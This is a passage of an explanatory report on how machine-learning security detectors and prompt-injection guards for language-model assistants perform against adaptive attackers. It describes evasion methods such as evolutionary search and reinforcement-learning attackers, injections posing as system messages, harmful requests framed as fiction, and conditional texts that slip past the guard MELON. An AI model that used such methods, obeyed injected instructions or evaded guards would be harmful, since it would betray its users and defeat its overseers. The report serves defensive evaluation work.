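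| Skylight, 2019, as in CERT Coordination Center | Cylance's commercial product | The product's inner workings | None per file, after a week's analysis | 50% (Cylance) to about 85% of files | Malicious code unchanged, text appended |
| CUJO AI, 2020 contest | Three malware detectors | Inside of one model, answers of two | 5,654 scans by all contestants | Winners achieved the maximum score | Sandbox |
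| CUJO AI, 2021 contest | Six malware detectors | Answers, plus some contestants' own models | 600 scans by the winners | 196 evasions | Sandbox |
| CUJO AI, 2021 phishing track | Seven phishing detectors | Answers | 320 | All ten pages got past every model | Page looks the same |
| Ennaji and colleagues, 2025 | Their own network detector | Side effects, including processor load | No direct queries | Share of attacks missed rose from 3% to 56% | Changes kept small |

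Hiding the scores explains less of this variation than one might expect. It slows attackers down, and Tramèr and colleagues needed 20 to 100 times as many queries to copy a model when scores were hidden. But even without scores, the attack in *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* succeeded with every file, and the recent Android attack with more than three quarters.

The false alarm rate probably matters more. The detectors that held up well in 2021 had to keep theirs below 1%, but because attacks are so rare, even that rate could overwhelm a large company's analysts with false alarms. A vendor selling the same detector would have to raise the threshold a great deal, and more of the altered malware would then score below it. The contest figures may therefore overstate how well these detectors would hold up in commercial use.

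Deployed products have some advantages over research models. Most combine several kinds of detection, so an attacker who evades the learned model may still be caught by a signature. Vendors can also change a product once they learn of a bypass, as Cylance did within days, whereas the PDF detectors stayed the same throughout a week of attacks. But vendors may add features that researchers would not, which can introduce new weaknesses. The CERT Coordination Center links the Cylance bypass to unusual design choices meant to let the product recognise trusted software.

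The attackers' skill also varied greatly. In the first two malware contests, most registrants never got a file past any model, although some may not have tried, while the winners got every file past every model. An average over all contestants would not describe either group well.

### Static and behavioural detection

A behavioural detector monitors what a program does when it runs, either in a sandbox beforehand or on the user's own computer. Such a detector should be harder to evade. An attacker can freely add fonts to a PDF, but a PDF meant to download more malware has to contact a server at some point.

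The PDF experiment gives some indirect support for this. Every variant that got past the static detectors had made the same malicious network requests as the original when it ran in the sandbox, because the search discarded any that did not. Every successful bypass therefore contained the evidence a behavioural detector would need. But the sandbox had a much easier task than a detector does, because it only had to confirm behaviour the researchers already knew about. A detector has to distinguish unfamiliar malware from all the ordinary software that also contacts servers.

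Malware also doesn't always reveal its behaviour in a sandbox. Before the experiment, Xu and colleagues had 9,688 malicious PDFs whose code appeared to use the network, but only 1,414 (about 15%) did so in the sandbox. The researchers blamed the imperfect simulation of a network and suspected that some of the malware could recognise a sandbox and stay inactive. A defender who relied on that sandbox alone would have seen nothing suspicious from most of these files.

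Running files is slow as well. The researchers' 16 virtual machines together handled 1,000 files an hour, so each file took one machine about a minute. A busy mail system can't easily delay every attachment that long, so a static detector is often used to select which files to run. In that setup, an attacker who gets past the static detector also avoids the behavioural one. Watching programs on the user's computer avoids this problem, but by then the malware is already running.

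Behavioural features can be as superficial as static ones. The network detector that Ennaji and colleagues attacked judged connections by features such as how long they lasted and how fast they sent data, which many intruders can change without weakening their attack. A detector is harder to evade when it relies on something the attack cannot do without. CUJO AI moved in that direction in 2022 by training its models on the interpreted page, because a phishing page must show the victim a convincing login form however its author encodes it.

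Xu and colleagues concluded that removing the weakest features from the two PDF detectors would not be enough, since all the features were probably easy to change. They recommended features based on a deeper analysis of what a file is for. MRG Effitas recommended combining signatures, learned models and behavioural detection. It expected attackers to get past the combination sometimes, though with more effort, and thought the extra detection would probably cause more false alarms.

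## How do the guards of language-model systems fare when probed?

Nasr and colleagues got past all twelve guards they tested, succeeding more than 90% of the time against most of them. They released the results in October 2025 and presented them at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Success rates were lower in later tests of some of the same guards, and one new model resists most attempts. But in all these tests, no guard that relied on a language model's own judgement stopped every attack.

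### The test

The twelve guards rely on protective wording, training on known attacks, separate filters or hidden checks. Nasr and colleagues tested eight of them in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces where an AI assistant uses tools such as email, calendars and chat. Each of the 80 scenarios they used pairs a user's ordinary request with a malicious task that an attacker tries to inject, such as sending private data to a stranger. The attack success rate is the share of scenarios in which the assistant carries out the malicious task.

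Nasr and colleagues tested the other four guards differently. RPO and Circuit Breakers protect against jailbreaks, so the researchers used HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. For StruQ and Data Sentinel, they followed the developers' own tests. To beat StruQ, an attacker only had to make the model produce a set phrase, which is probably much easier than getting an assistant to use several tools correctly. A 100% attack success rate against StruQ therefore doesn't show that it is weaker than a guard with a 90% rate in AgentDojo, and the researchers warn against such comparisons.

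The researchers chose the attacks that seemed most likely to work against each guard. For the AgentDojo guards, they used an evolutionary search with up to 800 queries per scenario. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, wrote new versions of the hidden text, eight at a time, based on a selection of earlier attempts and their results. Another language model rated each attempt from 1 to 10. The program also kept the best attempts of several lengths and styles, so it was less likely to settle on one idea too early.

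For the remaining guards, the attacker was a model trained by reinforcement learning. It had no safety training and was given the method section of the paper describing the guard. Each example allowed 32 sessions of five attempts, and the model received the response and a score after every attempt. Both methods gave the attacker much more feedback than most outsiders would get.

### Protective wording

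Spotlighting uses special markers to show the model which text to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request. Both are based on the assumption that an injection works by distracting the model from what the user wants. But many successful attacks presented the malicious action as something the assistant had to do before it could fulfil the user's request, so stressing that request gave the model no reason to refuse.

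RPO generates its protective wording automatically, using gradients to find text that makes the model refuse a collection of known jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues beat it 98% of the time with reinforcement learning, in one case by presenting a harmful request as material for a novel. A gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time. The researchers saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with these three guards and those that worked without them.

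### Training on known attacks

Developers can also train the model itself to ignore injections. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, start with ordinary examples that each contain an instruction and the data it applies to. They insert an unrelated instruction into the data. The undefended model then writes two answers, one to the real instruction (y₁) and one to the inserted instruction (y₂). Training adjusts the model to minimise

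−log σ( β log [ π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x) ] − β log [ π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x) ] )

Here x is the altered input, π(y|x) is the probability of answer y under the model being trained, and π₀(y|x) is its probability under the original model. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the constant β controls how far the model can drift from the original. The quantity falls as the correct answer becomes more likely and the hijacked answer less likely.

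This kind of training can teach the model a shortcut. When the developers always put the inserted instruction at the end of the data, the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, which was sometimes the user's real request. As a result, it completed only 15.5% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks. Putting about half of the inserted instructions at the beginning raised this to 84.5%. AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time against the finished model, MetaSecAlign, compared with 14.7% against the undefended model.

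MetaSecAlign and StruQ both train the model to separate instructions from data. Nasr and colleagues got past MetaSecAlign in 96% of scenarios and StruQ in every case they tried. They also got past Circuit Breakers, which applies a similar idea to jailbreaks, 100% of the time. Most of MetaSecAlign's training examples contained an instruction with nothing to make it look legitimate, whereas an adaptive attacker can invent a reason for the assistant to comply. The attacks that used reinforcement learning mostly imitated system messages.

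The StruQ test also produced some false successes. The attacking model repeated a phrase many times, which made the target likely to echo it. This earned a high score but showed little about the guard, so Nasr and colleagues checked all their reported attacks by hand.

They compare these failures to earlier work on image classifiers, where training on a fixed collection of attacks also failed. Generating new attacks against the model throughout its training did help, but only against the types of attack that the developers included.

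MetaSecAlign also depends on the application labelling outside text as untrusted. In a test on 1,000 prompts in *The Autonomy Tax* (2026), 32.0% of attacks succeeded when the application labelled everything as coming from the user, and 20.4% when it labelled the attacks as untrusted data. *The Autonomy Tax* considers the higher figure more realistic, because nobody knows in advance which text is an attack. But the application only needs to identify which text came from outside, and Chen and colleagues expect that it usually can.

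### Separate filters

A filter inspects text before it reaches the main model, or inspects the model's answer. PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector are small language models trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. Google's Model Armor is a commercial product whose design is not public. The search program received each filter's verdict and confidence score.

Many of the texts that got through looked like routine office notes. A filter that sees only the note can't easily detect that the action it mentions is not part of the user's task. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that text containing no commands similarly got past filters, because the filters had learned to look for commands.

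Stricter filters would also block more genuine notes. Protect AI's detector and PIGuard already blocked so much that an assistant built on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a guard. PromptGuard left the assistant almost as useful as before but stopped hardly any attacks, even static ones. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attackers.

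### Hidden checks

Data Sentinel prompts a separate model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text under inspection. If the model does not repeat the key, the text has presumably hijacked it, so Data Sentinel flags the text. The developers reported that Data Sentinel missed almost no attacks.

To test the guard, Nasr and colleagues assigned the main model one of two tasks, such as judging whether a message was positive or negative. The attacker, also a model, had to get past the guard and make the main model do the other task, such as detecting spam. Early in training, the attacker's simple attempts all failed. It then found a few that partly worked and improved them rapidly, until it could bypass the guard in every case. The main model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no guard. The successful attacks redefined the assigned task instead of telling the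 model to abandon it, so the guard had no obvious conflict to detect.

The guard MELON checks whether the assistant's actions depend on the user's request. It runs the assistant a second time on the same material, but with a neutral request, such as summarising the material. According to *MELON* (2025), which introduced the guard, it records every tool call in this second run. If the normal run contains one of the same calls, MELON attributes it to an instruction in the material, since the user's request was absent from the second run. According to *MetaPI* (2026), MELON then aborts the run, which leaves the user's task unfinished.

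With Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, as the assistant, the search got past MELON in 76% of scenarios with no information about how the guard works. By chance, it had found texts that triggered the malicious action only in the normal run. When the researchers gave the search program MELON's full paper and code, it quickly produced conditional texts, which called for the malicious action during the user's task but not during a summary. Its success rate rose to 95%.

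Keeping the design secret therefore stopped at most about a fifth of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. MELON's neutral request is more like a cipher's key than any part of an ordinary detector is, because the operator can easily change it. But changing it would probably not help much, since an attacker can make the malicious action depend on the user's real task without knowing the neutral request.

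He and colleagues argue that all these kinds of guard share a weakness. They check whether the retrieved text looks or behaves like an injection, rather than whether the assistant's next action serves the user's request. The attacker controls the text and can keep rewriting it, without changing the malicious task, until it no longer has the features the guard checks for.

### Static and adaptive results

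The table shows Nasr and colleagues' results for the eight AgentDojo guards. The first three columns of figures are for an assistant built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the MetaSecAlign row, because MetaSecAlign is itself a model. The static attack is a standard text supplied with AgentDojo.

| Guard | Static attack succeeds | Search succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed | Search succeeds with GPT-5 Mini |
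|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% | 69% |
| MetaSecAlign | 5% (developers report 2%) | 96% | 73% | not applicable |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% | 71% |

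PIGuard held up best with Gemini. Its heavy blocking alone does not explain why fewer attacks got through, because Protect AI's detector impaired the assistant just as much and still missed 90% of them.

The choice of model often mattered more than the guard. Against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the static attack always failed, even with no guard. A developer who tested a new guard only with this model and this attack would have measured a 0% attack success rate even if the guard did nothing. The search also succeeded less often against GPT-5 Mini, at rates between 47% and 81%. Nasr and colleagues believe they could have raised these rates by running the search several times.

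The paper also concludes that protective wording adds no robustness, but its own figures do not fully support this. With GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate from 75% to 47%, a drop of about 22 of the 80 scenarios. Chance does not easily explain a difference that large, although the search's results varied a lot from run to run. The same wording made almost no difference with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

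### People and programs

For their online competition, Nasr and colleagues set 40 challenges and offered $20,000 in prizes. Contestants wrote the hidden text themselves and could watch the assistant's reasoning and tool calls as it responded, which is more than most real attackers would see. They did not know whether a guard was present, although the search program had this information.

At least one contestant beat every challenge. Contestants found 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON. These counts are a poor measure of how hard each guard was to beat, because they depend on how many people tried and how often.

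The competition also included the same tasks without a guard. With MELON, the share of submissions that succeeded against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 11.1% to 0.4%. But with Spotlighting, the share against the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 28.8% to 43.7%, and it rose similarly with PromptGuard. Contestants won points for shorter texts, so anyone who found a bypass had reason to submit many variations of it. The increases therefore probably do not mean that these guards helped the attackers.

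The researchers compared human contestants with the search program on 29 scenarios that both had attempted. The search succeeded in 69% of them using up to 800 queries. Together, the contestants succeeded in all of them, and the best contestant needed as few as 50 queries.

But this compares a crowd, sometimes of several hundred people, with one run of the search program. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the program, and the program beat the other two people. So in late 2025 the program was already about as good as a strong individual contestant. The crowd probably did better because it had many people with different ideas, and defenders of a product open to the public have to expect the same.

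### What the developers claim

Sander Schulhoff, who described Prompt Sandwiching, and Chawin Sitawarin, who worked on StruQ, also co-wrote the study by Nasr and colleagues that broke the guards.

The current version of the MetaSecAlign paper makes fairly modest claims. Chen and colleagues report that their method is more secure overall than an earlier version against static attacks and GCG, a gradient attack. They call their work "an initial step" and recommend combining it with other kinds of protection.

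Resistance to GCG is weak evidence of resistance to a determined attacker. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared GCG with a search in which a language model writes and refines the hidden text. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the search succeeded 45.2% of the time and GCG 24.1%, even though GCG had full access to the model's internals. The researchers attribute the difference to GCG's instability when computing power is limited. Both attacks did much worse against GPT-5. The search succeeded about 5% of the time, and texts optimised on small models did not transfer to it.

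### Retests of the same guards

Other researchers have confirmed that adaptive attacks beat guards that do well in static tests, though not always at such high rates. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Zhan and others in which adaptive attacks beat all eight guards tested, each more than half the time. *PIArena* (2026) found that guards that work on one benchmark often fail on another.

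He and colleagues retested seven of the twelve guards on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used six adaptive attacks, including an evolutionary search with the same default settings as the one Nasr and colleagues used. The table shows average attack success rates and includes RETA, a new guard He and colleagues developed.

| Guard | Static attacks, Qwen | Adaptive attacks, Qwen | Adaptive attacks, Llama |
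|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 28.3% | 12.5% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 17.1% | 16.3% | 7.1% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 27.9% | 13.8% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 18.8% |
| Data Sentinel | 23.4% | 27.9% | 16.7% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% | 14.6% |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% | 5.0% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 2.9% | 3.8% |

These rates are far below those of Nasr and colleagues, but the guards account for little of the difference. Even with no guard, the adaptive attacks succeeded only 32.1% of the time on Qwen and 14.2% on Llama. The averages also include the weakest of the six attacks. Counting only the most successful attack against each guard, the average on Qwen is 41.8%. Small models may also fail at malicious tasks because they are not very capable. Without a guard or an attack, Qwen completed 62% of ordinary tasks and Llama 49%.

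PIGuard stopped about nine in ten of the static attacks that would otherwise have worked on Qwen, but it gave no benefit under adaptive attack. For the adaptive tests, He and colleagues used only 40 cases, chosen because they were vulnerable. This selection can't explain much of PIGuard's decline, though, because attacks on the undefended model succeeded at almost the same rate in both tests.

MetaSecAlign and Prompt Sandwiching did better, each cutting the success rate of adaptive attacks by about half or more on every model. MetaSecAlign seems to stop many moderately capable attackers but few strong ones, so the earlier conclusion by Nasr and colleagues that it provides "essentially no protection" against adaptive attackers seems too strong.

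### Newer guards and models

RETA trains the assistant to reason, before each action, about whether the action serves the user's request. To produce training examples, He and colleagues first trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning. They rewarded it for succeeding and for using strategies that earlier attacks had not used, because it could otherwise have kept repeating one strategy. They then trained the assistant on the successful attacks and rewarded it for ignoring the malicious task, completing the user's task and giving sound reasons.

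Adaptive attacks on RETA succeeded 7 times out of 240 on Qwen and 9 times out of 240 on Llama. The evolutionary search was the most effective attack, succeeding 7.5% of the time on Qwen and 5.0% on Llama. RETA did much better than the older guards, but these results come from its own developers, and the attacks were fairly weak even against an undefended model. The attacking model had also been trained only against the undefended assistant, so its training did not target RETA's weaknesses. Under adaptive attack on Qwen, the assistant completed the user's task less often with RETA (55.8%) than with MetaSecAlign (69.2%).

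Larger commercial models have also failed to protect themselves. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tried more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine set-ups in which a model held secrets. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. With their default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all revealed every secret. The only defence that held was ordinary program code that checked the model's answers before the user saw them. It let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

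Nasr and colleagues did not test designs such as CaMeL, which plans the assistant's actions before it reads any untrusted text, because most of their attacks could not have worked against CaMeL. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a protocol for attacking such designs adaptively.

The strongest recent evidence about resistance trained into models comes from Google DeepMind. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report that some recent models had almost stopped falling for attacks collected from people in a public competition. They therefore built a stronger attacker, a group of AI agents that shared notes and could make up to 320 queries per scenario. The agents tried to make the assistant use a tool unrelated to the user's request. This action was usually harmless,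 so a model could not resist the attack just by recognising a dangerous action.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted the strongest version of this attacker in 66 of 100 scenarios, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 10. Gemini 3.6 Flash and three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each resisted in only one. When weaker Gemini models attacked and only the first 150 queries counted, Argon resisted every time, so testing it only with those attackers would have made it look unbeatable.

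Google was testing its own models here, and had switched off the separate guards that normally surround them. In a smaller test with those guards on, the researchers attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 80 AgentDojo scenarios, the same number Nasr and colleagues had used, and succeeded in only 6 within 25 queries. A year earlier, the search by Nasr and colleagues had beaten an unguarded Gemini 2.5 Pro in every scenario, with a median of 13 queries.

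This suggests progress, but it is hard to say how much is due to the guards. The newer test used a different attacker and stopped after 25 queries. AgentDojo's tasks are also openly malicious, so a model may refuse them because it recognises the harm. Without its guards, the same Gemini 3.6 Flash had obeyed the hidden instruction in 99 of 100 scenarios when the action looked harmless and the attacker had up to 320 queries.

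## How many attempts does a break take, and is the number rising?

In developers' own tests, attackers mostly need more attempts to break the newest language models than earlier ones. But the average number of attempts can mislead, because a few weak spots often account for most of the successes. Attackers also improve, and a stronger attacker has quickly broken a model that withstood hundreds of attempts from a weaker one.

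### The formula and a test of it

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened in the attempts before it. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success within k attempts is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 1%, the attacker has about a 10% chance of success within ten attempts and a 63% chance within 100. Rearranging the formula gives the number of attempts needed for a chance q of success:

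k = ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p)

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker needs about 69 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. If the chance is 0.1%, the attacker needs about 693. Cutting the success rate to a tenth therefore means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts. That matters a great deal if each attempt takes the attacker time or money, but much less if a program can make thousands of attempts overnight.

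Published figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, provide a check on the formula. Gray Swan, a security firm, tested the model with attacks that people wrote for its public competition. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. With p at 4.7%, the formula gives 38% for ten attempts, which is fairly close, and 99% for 100, which is far too high. It gives 63% after only 21 attempts.

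The 63% is also a poor guide to how often hidden instructions would hijack Opus 4.5. The system card, the report Anthropic released with the model, has two charts. One covers only injections hidden in outside material, and the other adds jailbreaks and direct manipulation by users. The Decoder does not specify which chart it used. In the card for the next model, Opus 4.6, Anthropic says that it and Gray Swan later corrected errors in the grading. The corrected figures show hidden injections succeeding against Opus 4.5 within 100 attempts 16.5% of the time.

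### Why later attempts add less

The formula assumes that every target is equally hard to break, but a benchmark averages over different targets. Suppose 37% of the targets never break and each attempt on the others succeeds 7.5% of the time. A single attempt then succeeds 4.7% of the time on average, and 100 attempts on each target break nearly all of the vulnerable 63%. These two results match the reported figures because the assumptions were chosen to fit them, but the same assumptions also give 34% for ten attempts, close to the reported 33.6%.

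The third of targets that survived all 100 attempts may still be breakable. A target that breaks on average once in 10,000 attempts would almost always survive 100, but an attacker who could make 10,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of breaking it.

Differences between targets always lower the result in this way. If attempts on the same target are independent and each succeeds against target i with probability pᵢ, the share of targets that survive k attempts is the average of (1 − pᵢ)^k. This average is at least (1 − p)^k, where p is the average of the pᵢ, because (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p. The formula therefore gives an upper limit on the share of targets broken.

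The results for Claude Opus 5, a later model, show how much targets can differ in difficulty. Anthropic tested it on 14 scenarios in which the model operates a computer through its screen, and gave an automated attacker 200 attempts at each. With the model set to reason before acting, 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, or 0.54%. All 15 were in the same scenario, where the success rate was 7.5%, and none of the 2,600 attempts on the other 13 succeeded. If the scenarios had been equally hard, the attacker would have broken about nine of them. The average would therefore understate the risk to an organisation whose product resembled the weak scenario.

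An attacker who rewords one trick five times has not made five independent attempts, because a model that recognises the trick will probably resist every version. More varied attackers do better. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li), a benchmark presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, used three leading language models as attackers. Together, they found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one found alone.

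Either explanation could account for the shortfall with Opus 4.5, and the three published percentages aren't enough to determine how much each contributed. The table applies the formula to several tests. The last three rows use the same benchmark, but the success rates of Opus 4.5 and 4.6 come from different tests and can't be compared with each other or with those of the other models.

| Model and test | Success with one attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula predicts | Reported |
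|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, attacks from Gray Swan's competition | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, same test | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan's newer benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, same benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI), same benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |

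The formula overestimates the attacker's success every time, usually by more when it predicts a high success rate. A buyer who knows only the single-attempt rate can use the formula to calculate a rough worst case, but only for attacks like those in the test.

### When the attacker learns from each attempt

Gray Swan's benchmarks are static tests. An attacker who learns between attempts may do better than the formula predicts, because the chance of success per attempt (p) rises.

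Jain and colleagues built their benchmark to measure how repeated attempts affect an attacker's success rate. In each of its 21 scenarios, a language model attacks another model over up to 15 rounds. The attacker sees the defender's earlier responses and can change its approach, but the defender treats every round as a new conversation, so it cannot notice repeated attempts. Attackers succeeded in the first round 0 to 1% of the time, depending on the defender, and within 15 rounds 8.3% to 19.0% of the time. The scenarios, models and scoring were the same, so the extra rounds must account for the increase.

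It is less clear how much of the increase came from learning. If the chance of success stayed at 1% per round, repetition alone would produce a 14% success rate within 15 rounds. The first-round rates are also imprecise. The researchers released 945 transcripts covering three defenders, or about 315 for each, so a rate of 1% means only about three successes. Testing an attacker that gets 15 attempts without seeing any responses would separate the effects of learning and repetition.

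The benchmark also shows that two models with similar averages can have quite different weaknesses. Over 15 rounds, attackers succeeded 8.3% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.1% against OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a difference the researchers treat as a tie. But in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and only 7% against GPT-5.4. Chance is unlikely to explain that gap, even with few runs per scenario, because the 95% confidence intervals (36% to 80% for Opus and 1% to 30% for GPT-5.4) don't overlap. An attacker who can choose between products, or between tasks within a product, will look for scenarios like this one.

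Cisco, which sells AI security products, reported large differences between single-turn and multi-turn attacks on 15 commercial models. A single-turn attack consists of one message, whereas in a multi-turn attack the attacker continues the conversation, for example by rephrasing a refused request or making it more extreme step by step. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* gives these examples:

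| Model | Single-turn attacks succeed | Multi-turn attacks succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | about 18% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | low single digits | nearly 25% |
| Claude models (Anthropic) | low single digits | 11–16% |
| Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | relatively high | about 8% |

All three Amazon models did better against multi-turn attacks than against single-turn ones. Continuing after the same first attempt cannot lower an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once, so Cisco's two tests must have differed in more than the number of messages. The figures are therefore a doubtful measure of success after one attempt compared with several. The report's lists of the most effective methods also differ, with role-play and gradual escalation among the multi-turn methods and impersonation and paraphrasing among the single-turn ones.

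Cisco has a commercial interest in showing that models need extra protection, and it tested the models without the safety layers that companies usually add. The results are still useful for comparing settings of the same model. For xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, multi-turn attacks succeeded 88% of the time with reasoning mode off and about half as often with it on. A customer who left reasoning off to save money might not have known how much this weakened the model's defences.

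### Figures from the developers

Few developers publish success rates for different numbers of attempts. In early 2026, VentureBeat compared the documents for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, and only Anthropic's showed how success rose with repeated attempts. VentureBeat compared newer models after Anthropic released Opus 4.8 in May, and again only Anthropic's document showed this. OpenAI had published a single robustness score for GPT-5.5, which covered known attacks on one kind of tool. Readers cannot work out from that score how many attempts a break takes. OpenAI later added prompt-injection results for GPT-5.6, and failure rates were low for attacks typed directly into a chat and higher for attacks that arrived through tools or outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

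Most of what follows therefore comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models. Several of those tests used Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from people.

The results for Opus 4.6 differed greatly by type of task. In coding tasks, Shade never succeeded, even with 200 attempts per scenario. In computer use with extended reasoning, a stronger version of Shade succeeded in 17.8% of single attempts and broke 78.6% of scenarios within 200 attempts. Anthropic's additional safeguards lowered these figures to 9.7% and 57.1%. In browsing tasks without safeguards, a different attacker broke about 2% of 389 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. The attackers, scenarios and numbers of attempts varied across these tests, so the figures do not show that coding is safer than computer use.

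On the same test, Claude models became much harder to break over a few releases. With extended reasoning on, Shade's coding attacks broke 70% of scenarios within 200 attempts for Sonnet 4.5, 10% for Opus 4.5 and none for Opus 4.6.

The computer-use results are a reason not to rely on such a trend. With extended reasoning, Opus 4.5 initially withstood every attack there too, again with 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic then worked with Gray Swan on a stronger attacker, which broke the same model in 78.6% of scenarios. The first result therefore reflected the attacker's limits at least as much as the model's strength.

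Single attempts by the stronger attacker succeeded 17.8% of the time against Opus 4.6, compared with 28.0% against Opus 4.5. But within 200 attempts, the attacker broke the same number of scenarios for both models, 11 of 14. Anthropic notes that the test used simplified scenarios in which the model could always find the injection, so success rates in real use would probably be lower.

Anthropic later tested Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 side by side. The table shows how many scenarios the attacker broke at least once when the models reasoned before acting.

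| Task | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 4.8 with safeguards | Opus 5 alone | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browsing | 10 | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 on every task. The coding results may exaggerate its advantage, though, because Anthropic developed the attacker against earlier models and reused it on the newer ones. An attacker developed against Opus 5 might have found weaknesses specific to it.

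Safeguards helped less against a persistent attacker than against a single attempt. In coding, filters that inspect what the model reads cut the share of successful attempts on Opus 4.8 by about 70%, from 7.03% to 2.09%, but the number of broken scenarios fell by only about a third, from 23 to 15. If an attack works one time in ten and a filter stops seven out of ten successes, the attacker still has a 95% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts. To protect a scenario against 100 attempts, the filter has to stop nearly all of the attacks that would otherwise work.

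In browsing, the safeguards did stop nearly all attacks. Anthropic's strongest setting combines the same kind of filter with a second model that blocks dangerous actions. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* describes the result as close to immunity, but the attacker had only ten attempts per scenario, and even a test with no successes can't rule out a small success rate. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.8's system card reported that 0.5% of attempts succeeded with safeguards on, and developers who connect to the model directly do not get those safeguards. A company that builds its own browsing assistant should therefore plan around the figures for the unprotected model.

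Newer or more capable models are not always harder to break. VentureBeat notes that Opus 4.8 resisted attacks in coding less well than Opus 4.7. Without safeguards, attackers broke 71 of the 129 browsing scenarios for Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, but only 9 for Claude Sonnet 5. Anyone upgrading a model has to check its resistance to injections separately from its general ability.

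To compare its models with other companies' models, Anthropic used Gray Swan's newer benchmark of hidden injections, which includes 1,130 attacks selected because they had worked on several models. The attacks' success rate within 15 attempts was 2.0% against Opus 5, 5.5% against Opus 4.8, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate against GPT-5.5 was 20.8%, so OpenAI's leading model barely improved on this test between versions. The two other versions of GPT-5.6 did worse, at 30.4% and 43.9%.

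A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely to succeed than 15 attempts on Opus 5. The difference is large, but Anthropic published the comparison and was one of several developers who helped build the benchmark. Anthropic's models ran without extra safeguards, while the others ran through their public services, which may have had some. If anything, that would favour Anthropic's competitors. The test is also static, which is a more serious limitation because an attacker who adapted to Opus 5 would probably succeed more than 2.0% of the time.

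Claude Opus 5.5 followed in September 2026. Its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that it did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every injection test. But resisting injection does not necessarily make a model harder to misuse. In coding and computer-use tests without safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from its own user less often than the other models tested.

### How far a small success rate goes

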